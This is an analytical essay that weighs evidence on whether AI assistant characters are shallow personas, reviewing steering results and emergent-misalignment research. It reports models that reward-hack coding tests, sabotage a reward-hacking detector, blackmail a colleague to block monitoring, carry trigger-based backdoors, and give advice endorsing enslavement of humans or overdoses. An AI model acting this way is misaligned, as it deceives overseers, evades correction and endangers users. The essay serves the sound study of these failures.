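Many other features precede post-training. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that researchers can detect emotional content in a base model's activations as accurately as in the finished assistant's. The paper presents this as support for the persona selection model, which does imply it, but so does the ordinary belief that models learn most of their concepts from pretraining text. The result is evidence against the view that post-training builds the assistant from nothing, but it doesn't distinguish the shallow-character view from more moderate rivals.

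Other comparisons suggest that post-training adds something new. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that post-trained models can recognise when they are generating the text, whereas base models cannot. *Many Are My Names* (2026) compared the internal features active when a model answers normally, plays a role for a user and writes a story. The assistant's own features stayed active during role-play but were absent from characters in stories. On this evidence, a bard who answers a user's questions is largely the assistant playing a bard. That fits a default character with a wide range better than a thin layer that disappears when the model plays a role.

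### When steering fails

Published examples of steering tend to be the striking ones. Turner and colleagues showed the best of three attempts for each of their vectors and say they left out one of 12 vectors because its results were unimpressive. They measured a more modest effect when they asked a model to continue negative film reviews in a positive tone. Steering raised the success rate from about 45% to 56%, and the text became less than half as fluent by their measure. Turner had also found in the mazes that subtracting the cheese vector made the mouse ignore cheese, but adding it did not make the mouse keener on cheese.

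Later work found more systematic limits. According to *PERSONA* (2026), traits that conflict with safety training, such as self-interest, strongly resist steering even at high strength. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard method cannot extract a vector for some traits, and rejects the idea that researchers can adjust traits at will, like sliders. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, found that one model represents the days of the week as a circle. Steering in a straight line from Monday towards Thursday leaves the circle and crosses a region that represents no day. If parts of a character are also represented as curves, adding a vector will distort them. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a single straight axis probably misses some of what makes up the assistant.

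Lambert describes a comparison in which researchers gave models a character in one of three ways, then told them to drop it. Characters created by a prompt broke easily, and those created by steering held up in some models but not others. Models given a character by further training kept expressing its traits. Steering thus takes little effort partly because it changes little, and a character trained into the weights can be fairly robust, at least against a request to abandon it.

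Anyone who counts successful steering as evidence that character is shallow should also count resistance to steering as evidence that some traits run deeper. Researchers have mostly explained the resistance in other ways. *PERSONA* attributes it to the model's alignment constraints, which amounts to saying that post-training fixed those traits firmly. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* recovered one missing direction by borrowing a vector from a related model with different training, and concludes that a trait which resists the usual method may still be accessible. Both explanations may be correct. But a supporter who accepts such explanations case by case can keep believing that character is shallow whatever the results, and no supporter appears to have said in advance which steering failure would count against that view.

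A teammate objected to the conjecture about steering, arguing that a sound method should have produced more than one working vector in the maze. Turner agreed to become much more pessimistic unless a second was found within a day, and the first attempt produced one.

The shallow-character view could make a similar commitment, based on a claim in *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a philosophical study of which entities in a language model might count as minds. It says that researchers can now find "the mechanistic bases of coherent, repeatable personas". If steering and prompting bring out the same persona, then, they should put the network into similar states. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) compared those states, using a measure on which 1 means that two sets of activations point the same way and 0 means that they are unrelated. In the layers that matter most for safety, creating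 a persona through instructions and through examples produced similar activations, with scores of 0.83 to 0.92. When steering was one of the methods compared, the scores were only 0.11 to 0.20, and the same persona could be safe when created by one method and dangerous when created by the other. A supporter could reply that different methods can produce the same character, but would then have to say what makes it the same if neither its internal state nor its behaviour has to match.

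## February 2025: narrow training with broad effects, and who expected it

A single experiment changed the minds of some researchers who had doubted that characters explain much about AI assistants. It appeared in February 2025, more than two years after *Simulators*, so nobody could have built the early accounts of model character to fit it. People who know those accounts well still disagree about whether the accounts implied the result.

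### The insecure-code experiment

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT at the time, on about 6,000 examples, according to Boing Boing. In each one, a user who seems new to programming asks for simple Python code, and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning the hole.

The team then asked the model about other things. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) quotes its reply to a request for three philosophical thoughts, which said that AIs are superior to humans and should enslave them. When a user complained of boredom, the model suggested a large dose of sleeping pills and gave no warning. When asked to choose historical figures for a dinner party, it sometimes picked leading Nazis.

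The comparison models are the best part of the design. Betley and colleagues trained other copies of GPT-4o on three variations:

- The same kind of request, answered with secure code.
- Insecure code that the user had asked for, for example to teach a class on computer security.
- Harmful requests that the assistant agreed to, which produces a jailbroken model.

In a talk on 23 April 2025, Owain Evans, who led the work, said that the first two copies showed essentially no misalignment. The second copy was also trained on insecure code, so exposure to bad code can't be the whole cause, and it matters whether the assistant is deceiving someone.

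The referees who reviewed a later version of the study for Nature interpreted this control differently in their reports, which were published with *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. One referee took the control as evidence that training in effect strengthens the apparent motive behind a reply. Another thought that a request for teaching material might simply be a strong cue that keeps the model behaving normally, which would explain the result without supposing that the model perceives deception.

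The jailbroken copy is evidence against a different objection. The second referee argued that the result was unsurprising because Arditi's group had already found a single direction that influences refusal, so a narrow set of examples could weaken refusal everywhere. But Evans reported that the model trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests, while the jailbroken one did not. Weaker refusal also wouldn't explain why a model would praise Nazis, unprompted, to someone planning a dinner.

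The team also prompted a model to be evil, had it produce sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on these without the evil prompt. The sequences included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The second model became misaligned too, at least when questions were formatted like the training data. In another experiment, the assistant in the training data wrote insecure code only when a particular trigger was present. The resulting model misbehaved broadly, but only with the trigger, so testers who didn't know about it would have seen nothing wrong.

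Base models showed the effect, which bears directly on the shallow-character view. They tended to answer every question with code, so the team formatted its questions like the coding prompts in the training data. In that format, the base models were more misaligned than the finished assistants. This fits the claim that a model learns many characters in pre-training. It doesn't support the claim that post-training makes the assistant character only weakly stable, because a base model has no assistant character for the new training to change. If anything, post-training seems to have given some protection. The second referee thought the coding format was too close to the training data for the result to count as broad misalignment.

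Second, according to the first referee's summary, examples of insecure code did not produce the effect when the team put them in the prompt instead of training on them. The early accounts had emphasised context most, and if context selects the character, a prompt full of insecure code should have produced the effect. A supporter could reply that a prompt usually holds far fewer than 6,000 examples, but this was the study's only test of the role of context, and the result was negative.

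### How often the models misbehaved

The quoted answers are not typical. The researchers asked each question repeatedly, sampling answers with the usual randomness, and the same model sometimes gave a normal answer and sometimes an alarming one. The main test used eight questions. The researchers also wrote 48 others and pre-registered them, fixing the list before they saw the results.

Peter Johnson, commenting on a follow-up study, argued that the striking rates depend on the choice of questions. The table combines the figures that he took from the paper with Evans's description of the jailbroken model:

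| Model | Misaligned answers, eight selected questions | Misaligned answers, pre-registered questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure code | 20% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o, jailbroken | almost none | 5.2% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters, insecure code | 4–5% | 4–5% |

The referees' reports broadly support Johnson. The second referee noted how far misalignment fell on the pre-registered questions, putting it at around 3% or less for every model except GPT-4o. That is a little below Johnson's figure for Qwen, but both are small. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, the follow-up study, gives 6% for the coding version of Qwen.

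Johnson complained that Betley and colleagues had not explained how they chose the eight questions. If researchers pick questions for their dramatic answers, the average will overstate the effect. The 48 questions do not have this problem, so 5.7% is the better estimate of how GPT-4o behaved in general.

On the pre-registered questions, the jailbroken model misbehaved 5.2% of the time, about as often as the insecure-code model. This result is more damaging than the fall from 20%, because it gives no reason to think that training on insecure code does anything that ordinary jailbreaking does not. Evidence for a difference has to come from the selected questions, the refusals, and several standard tests. According to Evans, only the insecure-code model was significantly misaligned on all of those tests.

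Johnson also gave a rough breakdown of the answers from a model trained on insecure code. About 61% were acceptable, and far more of the rest were incoherent (33%) than misaligned (5%).

Later figures are higher. Evans said in April that GPT-4.1, a newer model, gave misaligned answers much more often than GPT-4o. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, mentions misaligned responses in "as many as 50% of cases". That figure is a maximum, so it doesn't contradict the low averages.

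The follow-up team obtained a stronger effect by training on bad medical advice, but Johnson did not think this showed much breadth, because both the training and the test consisted of advice in ordinary English. He saw these as much closer than a flawed database query is to a suggestion that someone murder their husband. The team replied that the dispute seemed to be about what counts as "broad", and that going from recommending the wrong vitamin to recommending a pyramid scheme was already a considerable leap. Johnson answered that he had a different intuition about how close the topics were, and that they probably couldn't settle the matter. He added that he was "kinda" just saying that emergent misalignment is real.

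The finding matters even at a low rate. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, an interview from mid-2026, Evans says that a model that sabotages its users' research 5% of the time would be unacceptable. But proponents of the shallow-character view still need to explain the rate. Nothing the early writers said would have let a reader calculate whether a retrained assistant would turn villainous in one answer out of 20 or in nearly all of them.

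### What the researchers' survey measured

Before releasing the paper, Betley, Evans and their colleagues surveyed other researchers on how surprising its findings were. According to Evans's description, reproduced by Boing Boing, respondents rated how surprising they would find each item on a long list of possible experimental results. The list mixed the real results with other plausible ones. Respondents generally found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

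This is better evidence than most claims about what people expected, because the respondents did not know the outcome and so could not adjust their memories to fit it. The list may have made the results look less surprising than they were, since it included possibilities that some respondents would not have thought of themselves.

But Evans's summary doesn't include the number of respondents, their scores or a description of the other items, so it is hard to judge how much surprise "highly surprising" represents. The ratings also don't show what respondents would have predicted instead, and rating an outcome on a list is easier than predicting it unaided. In the 2026 interview, Evans recalled the exercise slightly differently, as "a little survey" that asked people whether they could predict the result. The 2025 description is more detailed and dates from the time, so it is probably more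 reliable.

The survey also did not test the shallow-character view. A theory can imply something that its supporters have not noticed, and Evans does not say in his summary how many of the respondents held the view or were trying to apply it. The survey does show that the result was not common knowledge in the field.

In the 2026 interview, Zershaaneh Qureshi asked Evans whether anyone had predicted the result on theoretical grounds. Evans said he was "not really aware of some kind of theoretical model or conceptual argument" that would lead to this kind of generalisation. The first referee called the step from insecure code to misanthropy very surprising, while the second thought earlier findings readily explained it.

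### An explanation two months later

By April 2025 Evans had outlined an explanation. A helpful assistant is unlikely to write code with a hidden vulnerability, and a malicious one is more likely to, so each training example makes the assistant slightly more malicious. The training data doesn't reward good behaviour on other subjects, so the malice can spread beyond code. In 2026 he added that an assistant that is malicious when writing Python but good in every other way would have a very strange personality, one that rarely appears in the pre-training text.

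An invented example shows how much the last point matters. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1,000,000 to 1 to 20 on three characters: a helpful assistant, one malicious only about code, and one malicious about everything. Suppose also that either malicious character is 100 times as likely as the helpful one to write a given piece of sabotaged code. Four such pieces multiply the odds on both malicious characters by 100⁴, or 100 million, so the odds become 1 to 100 to 2,000.

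The probability of the helpful assistant is now close to zero, but the odds between the two malicious characters are still 1 to 20. More examples of the same kind won't change those odds, because both characters are equally likely to write such code. The breadth of the misalignment therefore comes entirely from the starting odds. Anyone who wanted to predict it had to estimate beforehand how rare narrowly malicious people are in the training text.

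By this arithmetic, the helpful assistant should have less than one chance in 2,000 after four examples, yet GPT-4o had seen about 6,000 and still gave acceptable answers most of the time. The mismatch doesn't refute the explanation, because real training doesn't apply Bayes' rule exactly and moves a model only part of the way. But it does mean that any account of the observed rate depends mostly on assumptions about training and little on the idea of characters.

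Evans presented the explanation as an interpretation of a known result, and ended his talk by asking whether anyone could predict such behaviour in advance. Some researchers came to believe in personas because of this experiment, so it can't also count as a success for the versions of the view they later wrote.

### The claim that it was obvious in advance

In 2026 Roger Dearnaley rejected the idea that nobody had foreseen emergent misalignment, arguing that it had been demonstrably obvious for more than a year to anyone who applied janus's account of simulators. The evidence is an argument that Dearnaley published in *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit* on 18 December 2023, fourteen months before the experiment.

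Dearnaley starts from the fact that deceit is complicated. Liars have to invent something plausible, keep their lies consistent with one another and keep them separate from what they really believe. A language model has learned to imitate all this from millions of human examples, so it already has what Dearnaley calls "an entire library of human deceitful and manipulative behaviors". If RLHF goes wrong and produces a deceitful assistant, the training will probably have reused those learned habits, because that is far easier than developing deceit from scratch.

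Dearnaley then imagined how the training might go wrong. Underpaid raters in a hurry give slightly higher scores to replies that flatter them. The model associates flattery with deceit, so rewarding a little flattery could favour an assistant that only pretends to be honest. It might drop the pretence once it noticed that it was no longer in training and had a chance to seize power.

Dearnaley's argument deserves more credit than Evans's answer gives it. It describes how limited bad training could lead to much worse behaviour through associations learned from human text. This is a conceptual argument for something like emergent misalignment, published well before the experiment. Dearnaley also proposed a test, in which researchers would find the parts of a base model that are active when it writes deceitful characters, then check whether those parts become more active during RLHF. If training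 instead built deceit from scratch elsewhere in the network, the argument would be wrong.

It still falls short of the result in several respects:

- **The kind of training.** Dearnaley blamed reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and receives sparse, imperfect scores. Betley and colleagues used supervised training, in which the model simply learns to reproduce given replies. The essay doesn't discuss supervised training on bad code.
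- **The breadth.** The bad behaviours in the essay are all varieties of deception and manipulation, plus a possible grab for power. Nothing in it implies that a model would admire Nazis or give dangerous advice to bored people.
- **The form.** Dearnaley expected a schemer who behaves perfectly until an opportunity arises. GPT-4o announced its contempt for humanity to anyone who asked for its thoughts.
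- **The rates.** There are none, and the key step is only that such an outcome "seems quite possible".

In making the case in 2026, Dearnaley quoted a slightly later passage, from January 2024, that extends the argument. Dearnaley added false confidence and confusing people with technical language to the list of bad habits, and also pointed out that a few per cent of the people whose writing the model learned from were psychopaths, and that others were fictional villains. These are whole characters rather than single habits, but the passage is still about reinforcement learning and tricks that win higher scores from raters.

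The missing step is that a psychopath is never misaligned about only one thing, so narrow training that brings out a psychopath must have broad effects. This step would have turned the earlier remarks into a forecast of emergent misalignment, but Dearnaley did not write it until 2026, as a paraphrase of the older passage. If GPT-4o had learned to write insecure code and stayed pleasant otherwise, that result would not have refuted anything in the 2023 essay.

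Dearnaley's own reconstruction shows why the forecast would have been hard to make. Dearnaley thought of several kinds of people who might write working code that always contains a security hole: a spy, a disgruntled employee, a hacker, a teaching assistant preparing examples for a class, and an internet troll who does it for fun. These people would behave very differently from one another outside programming. The spy would act like a normal assistant to maintain a cover, and the teaching assistant would really be a normal assistant. Only the troll would be obnoxious about everything, and Dearnaley would give the troll no more than about a 20% share. That is close to GPT-4o's rate on the eight selected questions, but Dearnaley knew the results before giving the figure.

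In the 2026 argument, Dearnaley warns that it is easy to fool oneself into finding something obvious in retrospect. Dearnaley also admits that nobody guided by the theory discovered emergent misalignment, although the experiments could easily have been done at least a year earlier, and calls this quite an omission. Two of the experimenters, Jan Betley and Daniel Tan, told Dearnaley that they had read *Simulators* but had not been following it, and that their results surprised them.

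Dearnaley counts this in the theory's favour, comparing the experimenters to naturalists who had read Darwin without being much influenced and still brought back specimens that supported him. This does rule out the worry that the team was looking for confirmation. But the naturalists could check their specimens against a published theory with well-known consequences. The experimenters knew the theory but didn't recognise their result as one of its consequences until someone worked it out for them.

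Of the older claims, Nardo's comes closest in form. He argued that training a model to be good makes the opposite behavior easier to bring out. Evans rejected this explanation in his talk because base models, which have not been trained to be good, showed the same tendency.

### A rival that also claims the result

Some pessimists about AI also count emergent misalignment as a success for their view. One commenter in an online discussion said it was exactly the kind of thing they would have predicted five years earlier. They think current training methods will make AI systems generalise in all sorts of strange ways, and that anyone can be confident only that developers won't get what they want. A model might come to care about controlling its own reward, some weird moral principle, or predicting text in a sense nobody intended.

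As a forecast of this experiment, that prediction rules out very little. It is equally consistent with a model becoming obsessed with prime numbers. It is even consistent with a model learning to write insecure code and changing in no other way, since the claim is that surprises will happen somewhere, not in any particular training run. The commenter acknowledged this, describing the prediction as one about a "reference class", a broad family of similar cases.

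A forecast of this kind can still be right. Unlike a more specific theory, it implies that researchers who learn to prevent emergent misalignment will soon meet some other strange generalisation that their remedy doesn't cover. The commenter drew this conclusion and thought that treating emergent misalignment as a special problem to fix would be learning the wrong lesson.

The person they were arguing with replied that the misbehaviour had a definite form. Earlier writing about AI risk had led people to expect complex, alien goals that were hard to understand, but the retrained models behaved more like cartoon villains. Zvi had described them similarly in *On Emergent Misalignment*, the week the paper came out, writing that they "grow a mustache and become their evil twin" and say whatever would sound most evil at that moment, with no sign of strategy. The first referee noted that theorists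 had mostly worried about AI that harms people as a means to something else, such as its own survival, while some of these answers expressed pleasure in human suffering for its own sake.

This is a good argument, since human text is full of cartoon villains and a theory of alien goals gives no reason to expect one. Its strength depends on how strongly each side should have expected a villain. Suppose the pessimist considers ten kinds of strange outcome equally likely, including open villainy, while the character account gives open villainy a 50% chance. The result then favours the character account by five to one. If the account instead gives it 20%, the share Dearnaley gave the troll, the advantage falls to two to one. No supporter published a figure before the experiment, so the size of the advantage depends on numbers people have chosen since. A later objection is that the account would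 also have fitted a null result.

### Villains without characters

The pessimist's theory is easy to beat because it is compatible with almost any result. Nearly any theory that makes a definite prediction will do better. Johnson's theory is harder to beat. On his account, a model learns concepts from text, including "misaligned". If training is too brief for the model to learn the examples exactly, it pushes the model towards every feature they share. The push is strongest towards bad Python code, weaker towards bad code in general, and weakest towards bad answers on any subject, in proportion to how closely the training text connects them.

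This account also predicts that the model would act like a cartoon villain. People have been writing about wicked creations since the golem and Frankenstein, and their stories link all the creations' vices together. Johnson saw no reason to treat misalignment as special, since a model could acquire "emergent sportiness" in the same way. The account also fits Evans's observation that questions formatted like the coding prompts drew more misaligned answers than plain questions did.

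Unlike most supporters of the character account, Johnson made predictions. He expected base models to need much less training before they gave misaligned answers. He also expected that training on bad answers would rarely get a model to comply with harmful requests, because a refusal depends on the question and the training had only changed the answers. Evans had already reported signs of both in April, so the predictions didn't come before the evidence, but Johnson derived them from his account without needing the idea of characters.

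The refusals are hard to explain if the assistant has become a villain, since a villain who recommends sleeping pills to bored users should also be willing to help with a bomb. Evans's answer in 2026 was that the helpful persona remains after the training as part of a mixture, so that sometimes the old assistant replies and at other times one of several bad characters does.

That would explain why the model refuses most of the time. But if the same mixture of characters answers every kind of question, the model should agree to harmful requests about as often as it gives unprompted malicious answers to other questions. If it agrees much less often, a supporter of this view has to explain why the bad characters appear less often when the request is harmful.

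## June 2025 to January 2026: experiments on the character explanation of broad misalignment

By the summer of 2025, researchers had two good explanations of the insecure-code result. Evans thought the training had brought out bad characters. Johnson thought it had strengthened a general concept of badness the model had learned from text. Both explanations are consistent with behavior such as inviting Nazis to dinner. Over the following months, several teams looked inside retrained models, tried to repair them, or changed what the training examples implied about the assistant.

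### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) first showed that the effect did not depend on code. For each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, the OpenAI team had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions and answer them correctly, with obvious mistakes, or with subtle mistakes. Training on either kind of mistake made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and training on the correct answers did not. In an example from OpenAI's summary of the work, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), the model was trained on bad advice about car maintenance and then told someone who needed money quickly to rob a bank.

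The team also used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. A grader gave wrong answers higher scores and provided no other feedback. A score carries far less information than a written example, yet o3-mini also became broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that the training had drawn on something the model already represented.

To find it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 2.1 million features, each with its own direction. They measured how active each feature was on 44 test questions before and after the bad training, took the 1,000 whose activity rose most, and steered GPT-4o with each. They kept the ten with the most control over misalignment. Adding the strongest of these to the original GPT-4o raised its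 misalignment score from 0 to 57%. Subtracting it from the retrained models reduced their misalignment, almost to zero in the model trained on insecure code but less completely in the one trained on bad legal advice.

The researchers worked out what this feature represented only after finding it. The texts that activated it most were mainly speech by morally dubious characters, including a German pilot laughing about strafing a crowd and a schemer in Harry Potter fan fiction, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. They therefore brought in the character hypothesis after the fact to explain the result. They had made one relevant prediction beforehand, training the autoencoder on the base model because they expected the important features to form during pre-training. They were right, but on Johnson's account too, the model learns its concept of badness in pre-training.

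Some details support the character explanation over one based on a bare concept. The feature stayed active across long passages by one speaker, and it was also active on jailbreaks that assign the model a persona. The retrained o3-mini sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or DAN in its written reasoning. However, fewer than one in ten of its chains of reasoning named any character other than ChatGPT, and the original o3-mini occasionally named one too.

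Other details make it unlikely that a single villainous character explains the results. Six of the other nine features were related to sarcasm. Steering with the toxic persona produced illegal recommendations in 54% of the relevant tests but no factual errors, whereas models trained on bad advice produced many of both. No retrained model behaved quite like GPT-4o steered with any one feature. A supporter of the character account would have to assume a blend of characters, and nobody had specified that blend in advance.

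The summary ends with a rule for predicting what training will do. Developers should ask "What sort of person would excel at the task we're training on", and then how that person would behave elsewhere. OpenAI drew this rule from the findings and left further tests to future work. From 18 June 2025, anyone could use the published character account to make forecasts.

### Bringing the assistant back

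Wang and colleagues took the model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it a little more on either secure code or correct health advice, using four examples per training step.

| Training steps | Misaligned answers, secure code | Misaligned answers, health advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| 5 | 15.0% | 12.9% |
| 10 | 4.1% | 5.7% |
| 20 | 0.8% | 1.2% |
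| 30 | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 35 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The recovery after health advice is more informative. Correct facts about health don't teach a model anything about code or dinner guests, so something general must have changed back. The narrow habit of writing insecure code was more persistent, since the model retrained on health advice still did it more often than the one retrained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. Wang and colleagues warn that their result covers only this type of misalignment.

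This is good evidence that a small intervention can restore the assistant, though the early writers on model character had not forecast it. The assistant may also be the more stable character, which would fit Garriga-Alonso's "good attractor" better than a weakly held character, but the number of training examples is weak evidence for this. The researchers repaired the model with about 120 examples after corrupting it with 6,000, but fewer might have been enough to corrupt it. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues sometimes produced broad misalignment by repeating just five examples of bad medical advice.

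In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported the reverse search, for features that had become less active after training on bad advice. The feature whose activity fell most was strongest on the marker that opens each assistant reply, and the texts that activated it reminded the researchers of ChatGPT's usual tone. They called it the "assistant persona" feature. Turning it back up brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, and the replies stayed coherent.

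Turning the same feature down in the original GPT-4o did little to make it misaligned. Weakening the assistant character is therefore not enough to expose a hostile one, as it might be if the friendly character were only a mask. The bad behaviour needs its own features to become active. The researchers again interpreted the feature after finding it, but they then speculated that training a model to adopt any other persona also suppresses the default one. That claim goes beyond their data and could be wrong.

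### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

Soligo and Turner's team found it surprisingly hard to train a model to give bad medical advice without changing its other behavior. After ordinary training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Adding good advice on other subjects didn't make the model give bad answers only about medicine. The misaligned answers to general questions disappeared only when good examples outnumbered bad ones by twelve to one, and by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

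The researchers succeeded by penalizing any change in the model's answers on other subjects. With this penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but no misaligned answers to the general questions. Compared with this narrow solution, the general one fitted the medical examples better with a smaller change to the model, and it lost less accuracy when the researchers added random noise to that change. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model became generally misaligned.

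In the discussion of the post, one of the researchers suggested why a model that gives bad advice on every subject fits the medical examples better than one that gives bad advice only on medicine. Training penalises a model by −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the example answer, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the general model always gives the bad advice a probability of 0.9, for an average penalty of 0.11. The specialist gives it 0.95 on 95 questions out of 100, but mistakes the other five for non-medical questions and gives it 0.001, so its average penalty is 0.39. A reader objected that models recognise medical questions easily. Another replied that a pain in the jaw might be medical or dental, and that even slight doubt increases the penalty.

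This explanation does not require characters. Training favours an unconditional rule because it is simpler than a rule with an exception. Traits with no moral content also spread beyond the training task. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model then used Spanish and capitals for questions unrelated to maths.

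Simplicity competes with the character account as an explanation of why bad behaviour spreads from one topic to another. It does not explain why one kind of badness leads to another, such as from wrong doses to admiration for Hitler. That spread requires the model to already have a single direction that covers both, and Soligo and Turner's team say they don't know why it does. The character account complements simplicity here by offering a reason, that the same people tend to do both in human writing. Johnson's account offers another, that writers call both things bad. The team set out to explain a known effect and did not use the character hypothesis to predict their results. The results also have little bearing on reversibility, since withstanding random noise is different from withstanding good training.

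### Asking for the bad behaviour

Under the character account, asking for the bad behaviour during training should prevent the model from becoming bad in general. In the earlier arithmetic, a malicious character was a hundred times as likely as the helpful assistant to write each piece of sabotaged code, so each example counted against the helpful assistant. But if the instructions include a request for sabotaged code, an obedient assistant will write it too. The ratio then falls from 100 to about 1, and more examples hardly change the odds.

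Tan and colleagues tested this by adding the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example and removing it after training. When trained on insecure code, these models still wrote insecure code, but their broad misalignment almost disappeared. A prompt of similar form that mentioned writing code but not errors did not help.

The February 2025 experiment had already shown something close to this with its teaching control, in which users asked for the insecure code. Tan and colleagues describe that control as a kind of inoculation, and Daniel Tan worked on both studies. The 2025 papers on inoculation turned a known control into a general method, so the basic effect doesn't count as a new prediction.

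They also offer an explanation that doesn't involve characters. If the prompt already makes a behaviour likely, an example of it is less surprising, so training changes the model less. This explanation applies to harmless traits, such as speaking Spanish, as well as to malice. When the maths examples began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but went on answering in English. In a harder test of this explanation, they first taught a small model that Bob speaks Spanish and Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, which it could do only through what the model had learned about Bob. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect.

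In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper published the same month, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) made a more definite forecast. They hypothesised that the better an instruction brings out a behaviour before training, the better it will protect against that behaviour. In four cases the correlations were 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90. The highest was for restaurant reviews, where the model had to avoid learning that any mention of ambience means a good score. In a fifth case, no instruction brought out any of the behaviour beforehand, so the rule could not be used to pick a good one. This was a real prediction and mostly successful, but it was about prompts, not characters.

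Inoculation prevents a change of character but does not reverse one. Prompts may also still trigger the bad behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that a short instruction about writing code could bring out broad misalignment in an inoculated model.

A minor result in the same paper is the hardest for the character account to explain. Tan and colleagues trained a model on unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became misaligned. Training on popular tastes had no such effect. Applying OpenAI's rule means asking what sort of person enjoys out-of-tune recorders, and the natural answer is a harmless eccentric. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model "perceives" malign intent in the examples, and the line about an evil assistant did reduce the effect, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result. Johnson's account explains the result at least as well,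 because people describe both tastes and deeds as bad.

### Old bird names and a dictator's biography

In December 2025 Betley, Cocola and colleagues published *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, which extended the method to harmless data. In one experiment they trained a model to name bird species using only outdated names from an 1838 book. When asked for a major recent invention, the model suggested the electrical telegraph. It sometimes described itself as an AI developed in the nineteenth century. Training on old German names for cities now mostly in Poland or Czechia produced a model that sometimes responded as if it were living in Germany between the 1910s and 1940s.

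These results show that a model can infer a whole historical period from a narrow clue, rather than a particular person. Some answers also expressed modern views in old-fashioned prose, and others expressed old-fashioned views in modern prose, which one would not expect from a single Victorian character.

Another experiment is much closer to the shallow-character view. The team trained a model on 90 harmless answers about its personal life, such as its diet and its dog's name, all true of Adolf Hitler. These examples included an instruction to answer in tags, and the team mixed them with ordinary training data. When a later question included the same instruction, the model answered as Hitler and wished for Germany to occupy Danzig. Without the instruction, it answered as the usual assistant.

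This result supports the shallow-character view, because the model acquired traits that its examples did not contain. None of the 90 answers mentioned territory. But a result from June 2024 made this less surprising. Researchers had trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities, and it inferred that the city was Paris and that people there like baguettes. The Hitler experiment went further, because its model spoke as the person the facts described instead of only identifying him.

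According to Dearnaley's 2026 review of these papers, the team presented all of its findings as surprising, although the experiments look like systematic tests of the idea that models simulate people and settings. The character account was available and may well have guided the design, but the team did not present it as a forecast. The Hitler experiment is strong evidence that character is involved, but weaker evidence on reversibility, because the model had also learned to behave normally when the tags were absent.

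### Cheating on coding tests

All the training described so far was artificial. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) used coding tasks from the company's real training. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by making a test program report success whatever the code does. The researchers chose tasks that could be hacked and told the model about the tricks, either in its prompt or through documents added at an earlier stage of training. The model soon cheated almost all the time.

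It then misbehaved in other ways. When asked to help build a detector for reward hacking, it deliberately left blind spots in the detector. It also blackmailed a colleague in a simulated workplace to stop a monitoring system from being installed. Two earlier Claude models had done nothing like this on the same tests.

OpenAI's rule fits this result well, since people who excel at cheating are often dishonest elsewhere. But the June paper already contained a milder version of the result. A version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on coding tasks scored 0% on the main misalignment test, yet it sabotaged safety checks in 33% of the relevant scenarios, compared with 10% for a model that had not learned to cheat. The November study therefore extended a known finding to a second laboratory, with much more alarming results.

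Its best test of the character account compared five prompts used during training. Two condemned cheating, one listed the tricks neutrally, and two made cheating acceptable, for example by telling the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script. Models trained with the first three prompts became broadly misaligned. Misalignment was much lower with the two permissive prompts, although the same behavior was rewarded in every case. Tan and colleagues had left open whether inoculation would work in reinforcement learning, so the test extended a published idea to a setting where it could have failed. The less-surprise explanation also fits, but less well, because the neutral prompt described the tricks in detail and still did not protect against broad misalignment.

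The model's misaligned reasoning also depended on how it had learned the tricks. When it had read about them in documents, 97% of that reasoning concerned getting a high score. When it had learned of them from a prompt, its motives were more varied and included self-preservation, inflicting harm and world domination. Dearnaley likens the model trained on documents to a drug addict who will do bad things only to protect a habit. The comparison fits, but the character account gave no basis for predicting this difference beforehand.

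The study's results on reversibility are less encouraging than the table of 120 examples. Training on people's ratings of ordinary chats made the model behave well in chats but not when it worked on tasks by itself. Penalising the cheating after the model had learned it undid most, but not all, of the damage. A persona built up by long reinforcement learning may be harder to remove than one produced by brief training on bad advice.

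### A paper that stated the hypothesis first

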